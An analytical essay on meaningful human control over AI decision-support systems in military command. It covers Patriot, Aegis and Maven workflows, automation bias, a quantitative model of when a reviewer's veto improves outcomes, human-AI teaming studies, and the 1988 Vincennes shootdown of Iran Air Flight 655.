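# Meaningful human control over AI recommendations in time-pressured military command

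## How machine advice reaches a commander

Meaningful human control is the demand that people have real, not just formal, influence over a use of force and responsibility for it. The phrase became established in the debate over autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, think this debate has overshadowed other military software that may matter more. These programs leave the decision to a person but describe the situation, classify what is in it and often suggest an action. Militaries call them decision-support systems. A shorter name is AI adviser, meaning software that recommends a military action or classification which a human must approve or may stop; a human refusal is called a veto.

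The process from sensor to decision is much the same everywhere. Instruments collect data, software identifies objects in the data, labels them and ranks them, and a screen shows the result to a person who approves or rejects it. This takes seconds to minutes in air defence and minutes to days in strike planning, where many more people handle the recommendation along the way.

### From radar to missile

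Patriot, the US Army's mobile air defence system, shoots at aircraft, cruise missiles and shorter-range ballistic missiles. Its basic unit, the battery, has a radar, a group of launchers and a control station in a truck-mounted shelter. A tactical control officer and a tactical control assistant run engagements from that shelter; a launcher crewman mentions both posts in an article by AFCENT, the US Air Force's command for the Middle East. The battalion above the battery has its own shelter with two more consoles, which the Army manual chapter *Patriot Air Defense System* assigns to a tactical director and an assistant.

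When an aircraft comes into range, the radar detects it and follows it as a track, a moving point with a position and a speed. The track goes to the control station's computer. Either the crew or the computer then classifies the aircraft as unknown, friendly or hostile, based on its location, speed, electronic emissions and response to IFF (identification friend or foe, a radio query to which friendly aircraft send a coded reply). The computer puts the most threatening tracks first on the display. If the officer decides to engage, the computer sends a launch command to a launcher by cable or radio.

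Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, charts this cycle, drawing on more than 35 years' work on air defence as an Army psychologist. Humans come in after the radar has detected and classified the object, and their task is to "apply outside information and context". They can also abort the missile in flight. So a useful veto depends on the officer knowing something the computer does not, for example, that a friendly jet with a broken IFF set is on its way home.

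In Hawley's account, the officer at the console gets permission to fire from an Air Force controlling authority, and battalion headquarters coordinates the batteries. Commanders decide much of the rest beforehand, when they write the rules of engagement and the criteria for self-defence.

Aegis does similar work at sea, joining a warship's radar, computers and missiles so that the ship can follow and engage many threats at once. The Navy staffs it more heavily than the Army staffs Patriot. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) reports that several qualified sailors, both officers and enlisted, work on identifying a single track, and that they can do so by hand even when the system is in an autonomous mode. They sit in the ship's combat information centre, where the senior person on watch is the tactical action officer. According to a Defense News account of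 one destroyer's watch, only this officer may fire in the ship's defence without the captain's permission. Otherwise the captain decides, often from spoken reports. When the cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, sailors passed information up to the captain and he ordered the launch, according to Time's *Blaming Men, Not Machines*. A captain in that position is judging a summary of a display, and each person who relays the information can add or catch a mistake.

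Both systems let a crew choose how much to hand over. Kahn and colleagues compare the settings, and the main ones correspond closely.

| What the system does | Setting on Aegis | Setting on Patriot |
|---|---|---|
| Shows a track for the crew to identify | Manual identification | Manual identification |
| Labels the track by rule | Identification doctrine | Automatic identification mode |
| Picks out threats and waits for a human to fire | Auto SM doctrine | Semiautomatic engagement mode |
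| Fires unless a human halts it | Auto-Special doctrine | Automatic engagement mode |

Under management by consent, the machine acts only after a human approves, as Patriot does in semiautomatic mode. Under management by exception, it acts unless a human stops it in time, as Patriot does in automatic mode. Much of the literature calls these arrangements "in the loop" and "on the loop". *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) reproduces the engineer Thomas Sheridan's ten-level scale of automation, on which the two are adjacent. At level five the computer carries out its suggestion if the operator approves, and at level six it allows a limited time for a veto and then goes ahead. The practical gap is wider than one step, because if the operator is distracted or undecided, the system holds fire at level five but fires at level six.

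Speed is the main argument for allowing exceptions to direct human control. Hawley, who is otherwise wary of the automatic mode, accepts that ballistic missile engagements are too complex and fast for humans to take part in directly. Aircraft leave more time, and are also easier to confuse with one another.

Identification and engagement are separate settings, so a crew can require an officer's consent to fire while the computer labels tracks. The officer then approves an attack on a track labelled "hostile" without having decided that it is hostile.

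### From image to air tasking order

The Maven Smart System plays roughly the same role in planning strikes as the control station does in a Patriot battery, but on a far larger scale. It came out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 to bring AI to its forces, and the data company Palantir is its main builder. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives the fullest public description. Maven gathers drone video, satellite images, radar, intercepted signals and documents on one map. The version at US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Computer-vision models search the imagery and put a yellow box around each possible target, and an analyst reviews the label. A user can then select the target and compare the distance, fuel and time to strike of the aircraft or launchers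 that could hit it. An algorithm ranks these options, and the user can order the strike from the same screen.

The chain from a machine's suggestion to a weapon can be very short. In a 2020 exercise at Fort Liberty, North Carolina, a program scanned satellite pictures and suggested a target, a decommissioned tank. After soldiers of the 18th Airborne Corps agreed that the program was right, the system sent a message to a rocket launcher (OODA Loop, *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven*, 2024).

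A target in a real campaign takes a longer road. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* lays it out in six steps, following the journalist Shashank Joshi:

1. A commander asks for options.
2. Intelligence staff build a database of thousands of possible targets, together with "no strike" lists of buildings such as schools.
3. A specialist known as a weaponeer matches targets to available munitions.
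4. A lawyer advises the commander on the consequences of particular strikes.
5. Planners turn the database into a war plan.
6. Operations staff turn the plan into air tasking orders for the units that will fly.

Maven shortens several of these steps by proposing targets, pairing them with munitions and assessing the damage afterwards. The commander keeps the authority to strike, and Pentagon policy still requires humans to select every target.

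In principle, this sequence gives people more chances to reject a bad recommendation than they would have in a Patriot shelter. The value of these extra chances depends on what each reviewer looks at. A lawyer who is told that a building is a barracks gives an opinion about striking a barracks. Unless somebody checks the original image or database entry, a wrong label from step two can reach step six after several reviewers have approved the recommendation.

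These steps now take less time. In a January 2023 exercise, the 18th Airborne Corps showed that it could put a sensitive target through its special approval process within two hours, according to the Field Artillery Association's *XVIII Airborne Corps BAS-T Employment*. The same corps used about 20 people to match a targeting operation that had needed some 2,000 in 2003, a comparison repeated in *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026). Much of the saving is in clerical work. The first head of Project Maven told an interviewer that staff used to spend 97 per cent of their time just gathering data. CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up decisions with no loss of rigour or judgement, but its evidence concerns speed and headcount, which do not show whether the smaller team rejects bad targets.

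Since late 2024 Maven has also included a large language model, at first Anthropic's Claude, and accounts of its role differ. Defense One describes the model as an interface that coordinates other modules and does not itself recommend targets. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, reports that commanders use the combined system to generate lists of targets ranked by strategic importance. Both accounts could be right if the older parts of Maven do the ranking and the language model only passes on the request.

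These systems are no longer experimental. A Pentagon official told a conference that Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, after the campaign against Iran (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). In October the Marine Corps opened it to all of its commands (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*).

### Fixed rules and learned ones

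Aegis in 1988 and Patriot in 2003 ran on rules that people had written, without machine learning. A Navy training text, *Fire Control Systems*, explains that Aegis operators control the programs through "doctrine statements", which set automatic actions for targets that meet given conditions. One doctrine sends an IFF query to any track inside a chosen area. Nadibaidze and colleagues point out that such software always gives the same output for the same input. Newer systems learn patterns from large amounts of data, and it is often hard for anyone to follow how they got from the input to the answer.

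The experience of a 1980s cruiser is still relevant to Maven. Hawley rejects the objection that lessons from older systems no longer apply, because they concern the job left to the human, which better technology does not make easier to prepare for or perform. The person at the console still gets a label instead of the raw evidence and has to decide, in limited time, whether the label is wrong this time.

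Rule-based systems and trained models also fail in similar ways. Hawley calls Patriot's engagement rules "brittle", meaning that they could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. Engineers had adapted the rules for the automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space, but Patriot worked in much more crowded airspace. A model trained on one kind of scene has a similar weakness when it is used on another.

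The comparison has limits. A modern classifier may be right far more often than a rule from 1988. A crew can also study a fixed rule and learn when it fails, which is harder with a model that its developers keep retraining. The old records are good evidence about the reviewer but much weaker evidence about how often a current AI adviser errs.

### Automation bias and alert fatigue

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's wrong advice, which Kahn and colleagues call an error of commission, or to miss a problem because the machine did not flag it, which they call an error of omission. The British Post Office scandal involved errors of commission. People trusted a faulty accounting system despite substantial evidence against it, which led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters, who run local branches. The first fatal American crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, in 2016,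 involved an error of omission. The software failed to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky, and the driver, who was watching a film, did not step in. Bode (2025), in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, notes that automation bias grows under pressure and stress, which are normal in a wartime command post.

Alert fatigue occurs when people pay less attention to warnings after seeing many irrelevant ones. Military Times' *The military's fabled human in the loop for AI is dangerously misleading* (2026) describes a radiation-treatment machine that kept halting with obscure error messages until its operators pressed P to proceed. The messages rarely meant anything, so operators got used to restarting the machine dozens or even hundreds of times a day. One operator restarted it several times during a real malfunction, giving a patient repeated overdoses.

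Hospitals also supply the most useful civilian comparison for military command. When a doctor orders a drug, the prescribing software may warn that it could react badly with another drug the patient takes. The doctor can then withdraw the order or override the warning by proceeding despite it. Researchers have counted very large numbers of these alerts, and experts have reviewed the overrides to judge which were justified. By contrast, military history offers a handful of investigated disasters and very little about routine cases in which someone approved a correct recommendation.

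Hospital software objects to a clinician's proposals, whereas a military AI adviser makes proposals to which the human may object. Time pressure leads doctors to dismiss the software but officers to accept its advice, so frequent overrides in hospitals do not show that officers would veto freely. Both settings can be checked in the same way, by comparing how the human responded when the machine was right with how they responded when it was wrong.

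"Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot," Admiral Brad Cooper of Central Command wrote in March 2026, in a statement that Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco quote. Bode warns that the human in the loop may be "ornamental", and a Chatham House researcher whom Klare cites fears that approval could become a mere formality. Cooper could be right and the critics could still have a point, since a person can make the final decision on every target and never change the list. It therefore also matters whether the human's power to refuse changes which actions a force takes.

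## When a human veto changes the outcome

### What "meaningful" adds to "human control"

Richard Moyes of the British campaign group Article 36 coined the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013, according to Wood (2026). At the time, the British government was assuring Parliament that weapons would always remain under human control, while its Ministry of Defence held that an unmanned aircraft could lawfully fire based on its own sensor data. Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) pointed out that somebody always sets some parameters of a weapon's mission, so a promise of "human control" rules out very little. The group wanted human control over each individual attack, with three requirements. Operators and planners would need adequate information about the target area, why a particular object was proposed as a target, the mission and the weapon's effects. A person must actively start the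 attack. Those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the result.

Article 36's *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013) gave the example that most later writers repeat in some form. Someone who presses a "fire button" every time a light comes on, with no other information, is in the loop but has no control.

The term "meaningful human control" soon became vague. UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, noticed people dropping the words "over individual attacks", which left unclear whether humans had to control the weapon, some of its functions or the attack. Diplomats now tend to say "context-appropriate human judgment and control", and US policy calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment". Wood thinks that some states had come to find the older term too political, but that its intent survives in the new wording.

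Philosophers have tried to say what the control consists of. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, start from a theory of moral responsibility by John Fischer and Mark Ravizza. On that theory I control an action if the process that led to it would have responded to good reasons for acting otherwise, and if the process is my own. From this they draw two conditions for a system made up of people and machines:

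- **Tracking.** The system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the humans behind it, and to the facts those reasons depend on.
- **Tracing.** It is possible to trace the outcome back to at least one human in the chain of design and operation. A drunk driver may be incapable of controlling the car when it crashes, but responsibility traces back to the decision to drink.

Tracking depends on what would happen in other circumstances. A method for telling whether children are present at a target tracks that fact if it would report children when they were there and not when they were absent. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven contrast this with an image classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. It did well on the photographs it had, but it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. An officer who has approved a hundred correct recommendations might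 likewise have approved an incorrect one, and the record does not show whether they would have.

Wood disputes the idea that control requires tracking. His example is a thermostat that he can only set in the morning. If he forgets that a visitor with a medical condition will fall ill in a cold room, he has neglected a duty, but he still had control of the thermostat. He seems right about the thermostat, and the example supports his larger claim that commanders can exercise control in advance. It is less relevant to a veto, because a reviewer is there to catch what people forgot earlier.

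Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026), in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, extend the demand for meaningful human control from autonomous weapons to AI advisers. They argue that this is necessary even though a human always takes the final decision with an adviser, because time pressure, too much information and incentives from above can prevent that human from checking anything. This leaves a "procedural façade of control". Unlike an autonomous weapon, which may itself act wrongly, an adviser may distort what people believe before they act. Amoroso et al. therefore ask that decision-makers be able to assess whether the system's account of the situation is true, form a considered judgement of its recommendation, estimate the real effects of acting on it, and filter its advice.

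### The argument from approval

Admiral Cooper's assurance that humans will always make the final decision relies on an argument that officials rarely spell out:

1. A human approves every recommendation before the force acts on it.
2. Approving a recommendation expresses the human's judgement that the action is right.
3. So a human controls the use of force.

It is easy to establish whether a human approved a recommendation, at least under management by consent, because the system keeps a log. If approval also expresses judgement, it is reasonable to conclude that the human has meaningful control. The argument therefore depends almost entirely on whether approval expresses judgement. A log cannot show this, because an officer who studied a target for an hour and one who clicked after a glance leave the same entry.

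Villar's *Beyond Anthropic's Red Line* challenges this premise on legal grounds. Judging whether a target is lawful means weighing the circumstances, such as whether a civilian is taking a direct part in the fighting at that moment. Villar argues that an AI adviser that generates target profiles selects the features it has classed as relevant and gives the operator a finished target, without the context that would give the data meaning. In Villar's view, operators can exercise judgement when software only displays information, but not when they authorise a machine-made profile. Villar is right that authorising a target and judging it are separate acts, but the claim that authorising a profile leaves no room for judgement is too strong as a general rule. A reviewer may have context from elsewhere, such as a radio call or a second image, and some studies described below found that people used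 such knowledge to reject bad advice.

Approval expresses a judgement about a particular recommendation only if the reviewer would probably have refused it had it been wrong. This is the tracking condition applied to one reviewer, and with enough cases one can count how often that reviewer refuses wrong recommendations.

### Four reviewers

A nominal veto is a power to refuse recommendations that exists in procedure, whether or not it affects outcomes. A veto is effective if reviewers use it markedly more often on wrong recommendations than on right ones. The difference between those two veto rates is the reviewer's discrimination. For example, a reviewer who vetoes 60 per cent of wrong recommendations and 5 per cent of right ones has a discrimination of 55 percentage points.

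Suppose an AI adviser makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong, and four reviewers each review all of them. Reviewer A approves everything. Reviewer B vetoes 10 per cent at random. Reviewer C vetoes 60 per cent of the wrong ones and 5 per cent of the right ones. Reviewer D is as careful as C but cannot catch 80 of the 100 errors, because D and the adviser rely on the same faulty data.

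| Reviewer | Wrong ones vetoed | Right ones vetoed | Veto rate | Discrimination | Wrong among those approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 of 100 | 0 of 900 | 0% | 0 points | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| B | 10 of 100 | 90 of 900 | 10% | 0 points | 90 of 900 (10%) |
| C | 60 of 100 | 45 of 900 | 10.5% | 55 points | 40 of 895 (4.5%) |
| D | 12 of 100 | 45 of 900 | 5.7% | 7 points | 88 of 943 (9.3%) |

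B refuses 100 recommendations and would look conscientious in an audit that counted vetoes. But the recommendations B approves are as likely to be wrong as the full set, so a commander could get the same result by cancelling a tenth of the strikes at random. C refuses almost the same number and cuts the error rate by more than half. Their veto rates, 10 and 10.5 per cent, are too close to show this difference. A military that reports only that its officers reject a tenth of the machine's recommendations has therefore not shown that they exercise control.

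D catches 12 of the 20 errors that inspection could reveal, the same rate as C, and approves the other 80 because they look correct. D therefore provides only a small part of the benefit C does, despite being just as diligent and skilled. More training would not help D much, because even a perfect reviewer in D's position would approve those 80 wrong recommendations.

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied bail judges in a large American city who receive an algorithm's recommendation to release or detain a defendant and often override it. It compared the rate of misconduct among the defendants each judge released with the rate the algorithm would have produced by releasing the same share, which removes the effect of a judge's leniency. When they overrode the algorithm, 90 per cent of the judges did worse than it and 10 per cent did better.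 Nearly 70 per cent did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random.

The better and weaker judges overrode the algorithm at similar rates and for defendants who looked similar on paper. As far as Angelova and colleagues could tell, the better judges made better use of facts the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the better judges gave more importance to mental health, drug use and money, while the weaker judges gave more to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also became harsher towards low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else had committed a serious violent offence while on release.

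### When refusing is worth it

Discrimination does not settle whether a veto does any good, because refusing a correct recommendation also has a cost. Call the loss from a wrong action Lw and the loss from refusing a right one Lm. If a reviewer thinks the recommendation is wrong with probability p, approving it has an expected loss of p × Lw, and refusing it has an expected loss of (1 − p) × Lm. Refusal is better when

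p × Lw > (1 − p) × Lm, that is, when p > Lm / (Lw + Lm).

If an unidentified aircraft might be an airliner, and shooting down an airliner is nine times as bad as holding fire against a real attacker, the officer should refuse to fire once the chance of error passes 10 per cent. For an incoming ballistic missile, holding fire may be the worse error. If letting a warhead through is nine times as bad as wasting an interceptor, the officer should fire unless at least 90 per cent sure that the warning is false. People will disagree about these ratios, which the formula does not supply. It shows that "when in doubt, refuse" is good advice only when acting wrongly is much worse than wrongly refusing.

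The same rule can tell a reviewer how strong the contrary evidence has to be. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, a 2026 paper on testing how well people check AI work, gives it in the form used by signal detection theory, which models how people tell a signal from noise. In the notation used here, a reviewer should refuse when the evidence is more likely under an error than under a correct recommendation by a factor of at least

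(probability right / probability wrong) × (Lm / Lw).

With equal losses and one recommendation in ten wrong, the factor is nine. If only one in a hundred is wrong, it rises to 99. A reviewer therefore needs much stronger grounds to veto a very accurate system, and a vague unease that justified a veto with a less accurate one may no longer be enough.

Of the four reviewers, C prevents 60 wrong actions and blocks 45 right ones, so C's vetoes do net good as long as Lw is more than three-quarters of Lm. That condition may not hold in missile defence. If letting a missile through is twice as bad as wasting an interceptor, C's vetoes prevent 60 units of loss and cause 90, and the crew would have been safer with A. D's vetoes break even only when Lw reaches 3.75 times Lm, and B's only when it reaches nine times. If wrong actions are worse than that, the force would do even better to ignore the adviser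 altogether.

C can also become harmful if the adviser improves and C stays the same. If the adviser's errors fall from 100 to 10 in 1,000, C catches six of them and blocks about 50 correct recommendations. C's discrimination is still 55 points and the veto is still effective by the definition above, but it now does more good than harm only if a wrong action is more than eight times as bad as a wrongful refusal. That may well be true for a strike on a family home, but it is almost certainly not true for a recommendation to move a radar.

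A reviewer's ability to tell wrong recommendations from right ones is different from their readiness to refuse. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) warns that studies which measure only accuracy, or agreement with the machine, can miss a shift in how much evidence people demand. Signal detection theory measures ability by d′ = Φ⁻¹(H) − Φ⁻¹(F), where H is the veto rate on wrong recommendations, F is the rate on right ones and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution. For C, d′ is about 1.9. A more suspicious reviewer with the same d′ might veto 80 per cent of the wrong recommendations, but would then also veto about 15 per cent of the right ones, or roughly 130 rather than C's 45. Catching 20 more errors justifies the extra mistaken vetoes only if Lw is more than about four times Lm. A commander can change a reviewer's readiness to refuse by giving an order or changing the rules of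 engagement. Ability is harder to raise, and in D's case it depends on getting better data.

*The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) applies the same theory to weapons that classify targets, and gives the human and the machine separate sensitivities and thresholds. The two can disagree about a target because one is better at distinguishing targets from non-targets, or only because one has a stricter threshold.

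### What experiments on human-AI teams have found

For some time, the best-known finding was that adding a human to a machine does not usually improve decisions. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In more than 95 per cent of the systems, a human made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, much as a reviewer does in a command post. The combinations did better than humans alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the human or the AI alone by 0.23. In tasks that required choosing among fixed options, that shortfall was 0.27.

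When humans outperformed the AI, the two together beat either alone by 0.46, but when the AI was better, adding the human lowered performance by 0.54. Both results appeared in one experiment with the same interface and an AI that was right 73 per cent of the time. On bird photographs, people scored 81 per cent alone and 90 per cent with the AI. On spotting fake hotel reviews, they scored 55 per cent alone and 69 per cent with the AI, so they would have done better to accept every AI recommendation. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to distrust advice about it.

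These experiments are now old, and most tested AI that predates the current language models. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on human oversight of AI, notes that the 2024 review found no overall effect in either direction among its studies from 2022 and 2023. Newer evidence does not support reading that result as a sign that the losses were fading. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, had AI agents repeat the review for generative AI and collected 1,955 results from 420 papers. Humans working with AI again did better than humans alone, by 0.53. In the 171 results where researchers had also tested the AI alone, the combination fell 0.35 short of the human or the AI alone, whichever was better. Teams did better where human and AI handled different parts of the task, though the comparison cannot show that dividing the task caused the improvement.

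*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) reports more encouraging results, with people gaining 16 to 24 percentage points when they work with AI, even on items the AI cannot solve alone. Those gains are measured against people working without AI, so they are compatible with the less favorable results from comparing the team with whichever partner does better alone.

I would hesitate to conclude from these averages that a force should remove its reviewers. Accuracy scores usually treat the two kinds of error as equally bad, which means setting Lw equal to Lm. In the example where only 10 recommendations in 1,000 are wrong, A's approvals are 99 per cent accurate and C's decisions about 95 per cent, yet C is the better reviewer if a wrong strike is ten times as bad as a missed one. Participants could also usually give their own answer, whereas an officer with a veto may only be able to reject a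 recommendation.

Studies that report results separately for the AI's right and wrong answers bear more directly on whether a human veto changes the outcome, but they disagree. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 items on which a model had low confidence. One form of AI help raised people's accuracy by 17.4 points where the model was right. Where it was wrong, the change was 5.3 points, too small to distinguish from chance, and people who saw the model's outputs adopted its wrong answers more often than not. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) found that people reviewing court cases caught most of the AI's mistakes and gained more from its correct advice than they lost by following its incorrect advice. The court reviewers may have done better partly because they could reread a file against a legal requirement, and a radar track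 offers less to reread.

### Five conditions for an effective veto

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) finds the research on oversight mixed and notes that laws still require "effective" oversight, without a settled idea of what that means. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) divides the requirements into what overseers need to know and what they need to be able to do. A more detailed list is useful for a veto in military command. A reviewer is likely to tell good recommendations from bad ones only with relevant information, some independence from the machine, enough time, the authority to refuse, and consequences for refusing that the reviewer can bear.

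Information here means knowledge that bears on whether this recommendation is wrong. Staff on a child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, use a risk score from 1 to 20 to help decide which calls to investigate. For a time, a software fault miscalculated some of the inputs and staff saw wrong scores, usually off by a little. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, later recalculated the scores and found that staff had been less likely to follow the recommendation when the displayed score was wrong. Staff did not know about the fault, but they had the caller's account and the family's records, and could notice when a score did not fit. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) reports a similar result for people checking facts with an AI assistant. Showing them the evidence and search results, but not the AI's verdict, was the only form of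 help that improved their accuracy when the AI was right without reducing it when the AI was wrong.

D lacks independence. A second opinion is valuable to the extent that it makes different errors from the first. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses in which groups of doctors and AI models did better than either alone because their different errors tended to cancel out.

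The evidence is mixed on whether reviewers should always decide before they see the machine's answer. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) compared giving people AI advice with a procedure in which a human and the AI judged separately and another human settled disagreements. Across ten datasets, the separate judgements were more accurate overall, mainly because the AI was usually right and the second human tended to side with it. But people who received the AI's advice were better at rejecting it when it was wrong. A force that cares most about avoiding a few terrible errors might therefore prefer to show reviewers the advice, despite the lower overall accuracy. Under either procedure, the human's judgement has to rest on different data from the machine's, and changing the order of the steps can't guarantee that.

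Amoroso and colleagues distinguish between inherent and induced scarcity of time. Scarcity is inherent when nobody can extend the time available, as with a nuclear missile, which usually arrives less than 30 minutes after launch. It is induced when superiors expect people to keep pace with the machine's output, and superiors can end it by changing that expectation. A faster AI system does not necessarily leave its user more time, since someone still has to check its output.

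A person can have a veto without having the final say. In Allegheny County, the highest scores carried a "mandatory" label, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to drop such a case. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that staff still went against wrong scores more often than correct ones. A refusal, or a request for approval to refuse, must be able to stop the action before it happens, so an officer who can only record an objection while the strike goes ahead has no veto.

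The last condition is motive. Someone with the knowledge and power to refuse may still find it safer to agree. Amoroso and colleagues cite the worry that an operator who overrides the system "will be personally blamed if the override goes wrong", whereas one who follows a bad recommendation can blame the AI. The economist Albright compared bail judges' decisions in cases with and without an algorithmic recommendation. In marginal cases, a recommendation to be lenient raised lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent, which is consistent with judges feeling less exposed to blame if the decision turned out badly.

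If a wrong strike is nine times as bad for the world as a missed one, an officer should refuse any recommendation with more than a 10 per cent chance of being wrong. But if either mistake would damage the officer's career equally, self-interest favours refusing only when that chance exceeds 50 per cent. The officer may therefore approve a recommendation with a 30 per cent chance of being wrong, even while fully aware of the danger.

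Meeting all five conditions does not guarantee a good reviewer. The bail judges in the study by Angelova and colleagues could see facts the algorithm could not and had clear authority to override it, yet most of them still chose badly. Some people are poor at telling useful private knowledge from noise. A force that wants reviewers like C can identify them only by tracking how well each reviewer's decisions turn out.

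### Can a veto work without being used?

Counting refusals can understate a veto's effect, because the prospect of a veto may change which cases staff submit. Intelligence staff who know that a strict lawyer will read their target file may leave out the weak cases, and the lawyer then has little to refuse. Even the most respected reviewer could appear to approve everything automatically if judged by refusals alone.

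The objection is a strong reason not to judge reviewers by their veto rate, but a weaker reason not to judge them by their discrimination. Suppose that staff expect C's scrutiny and drop half of the wrong recommendations, so that C receives 50 wrong and 900 right ones. C vetoes 30 of the wrong and 45 of the right. Of the 875 recommendations C approves, 20 are wrong, or 2.3 per cent, down from 4.5 per cent. C's veto rate falls from 10.5 to 7.9 per cent, but discrimination stays at 55 points because it depends on the shares C vetoes, which are still 60 per cent of the wrong recommendations and 5 per cent of the right ones.

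Deterrence also requires a reviewer who would refuse a bad recommendation. Staff have no reason to take more care for A, who approves everything, or for B, whose refusals are unrelated to the quality of their work. Fear of refusal can also affect only people. Having a strict colonel on duty does not improve a targeting model's recommendations unless developers use the colonel's refusals to correct the model.

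If deterrence works very well, there may be too few errors to show how good a reviewer is. A reviewer who caught the only two wrong recommendations in a year might be excellent or lucky. The force could test the reviewer by inserting some recommendations it knows to be wrong, in an exercise or with a safeguard against anyone acting on them, and seeing which ones the reviewer stops.

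## Misreading the display on Aegis cruisers

Two shootdowns by US Navy cruisers test the first condition for an effective veto, which is having information that shows a recommendation to be wrong. On 3 July 1988 USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz and killed all 290 people on board. In December 2024 USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea and nearly hit a second. Both ships had the Aegis system, and Navy investigators reconstructed what each crew knew. The Vincennes crew misread the system's correct data about the airliner, while the people on watch on Gettysburg did not know that their data was poor.

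### Seven minutes in the Strait of Hormuz

The main source on Flight 655 is the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty. His team had the ship's data tapes, which recorded radar measurements and most of the operators' button presses, so it could compare what the crew remembered with what the consoles had displayed.

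Vincennes had been exchanging fire with Iranian gunboats for about four minutes when the airliner took off for Dubai, 27 minutes behind schedule. It left from Bandar Abbas, an airport that airlines share with the Iranian air force.

| Local time | Recorded range and altitude | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 10:17 | 47 miles, 900 feet | Radar detects the aircraft over the runway |
| 10:19 | 40 miles, 4,000 feet | Vincennes sends the first radio warning |
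| 10:20 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet | A crewman reports a military IFF reply and a possible F-14 fighter; one of the ship's guns jams |
| 10:21 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet | The ship tells the task force commander it will fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turns away; he agrees but orders a warning first |
| 10:22 | 20 miles, about 10,000 feet | Captain Will Rogers holds fire |
| 10:23 | 16 miles, 11,230 feet | The frigate Sides sends the last civilian-frequency warning; reports of a descent begin late in this minute |
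| 10:24:05 | 12 miles, over 12,000 feet | Rogers turns the firing key |
| 10:24:43 | 8 miles, 13,500 feet | Two missiles hit the airliner |

The aircraft never stopped climbing. It stayed inside its assigned airway and sent the same civilian IFF code from take-off until the missiles hit.

The crew put a lot of weight on the aircraft's silence. American ships sent five warnings on the military distress frequency, although the task force's briefing said that commercial aircraft would not answer on it. They sent four more on the civilian distress frequency. The warnings from Vincennes addressed an "unknown" or "unidentified" aircraft and gave its course and speed, so a pilot had to work out which aircraft was meant. Only the last warning, from Sides, included the IFF code. Fogarty thought that the pilot was probably not listening, because he was busy with the climb and had to talk to two control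 centres. Responding to a warning could also be dangerous. A month earlier, a British Airways crew near Dubai had obeyed a Navy ship's instruction to turn and nearly collided with another airliner.

### How an airliner became an F-14

Aircraft answer IFF queries in several modes. Civil and military aircraft both use Mode III, but only military aircraft use Mode II. American intelligence had linked the Mode II code 1100 to Iranian F-14s. The airliner sent only a Mode III code, 6760.

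Vincennes's identification supervisor selected the airliner on his console as it left the runway and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. A separate indicator showed him raw IFF replies from a distance he set by hand. He did not change that distance as the airliner flew towards the ship, so the indicator kept showing replies from the airfield. The supervisor saw the code "1100" and told the crew that the aircraft was a possible F-14. A military aircraft on the ground had probably sent the code, and unusual atmospheric conditions carried the signal much further than normal.

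The main Aegis system matches each reply to a track before displaying it, and it never matched a Mode II reply to this aircraft's track. The tactical information coordinator, a petty officer who reported on the air tracks, queried the aircraft again and got only a Mode III reply, but within about a minute he was announcing it as an F-14. Another operator put the label "F-14" beside the track on a large screen, which did not show that the label rested on a single reading.

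The supervisor's indicator worked independently of the main system's matching, but in this case that independence led to the mistake, because he did not realise which aircraft the indicator was picking up.

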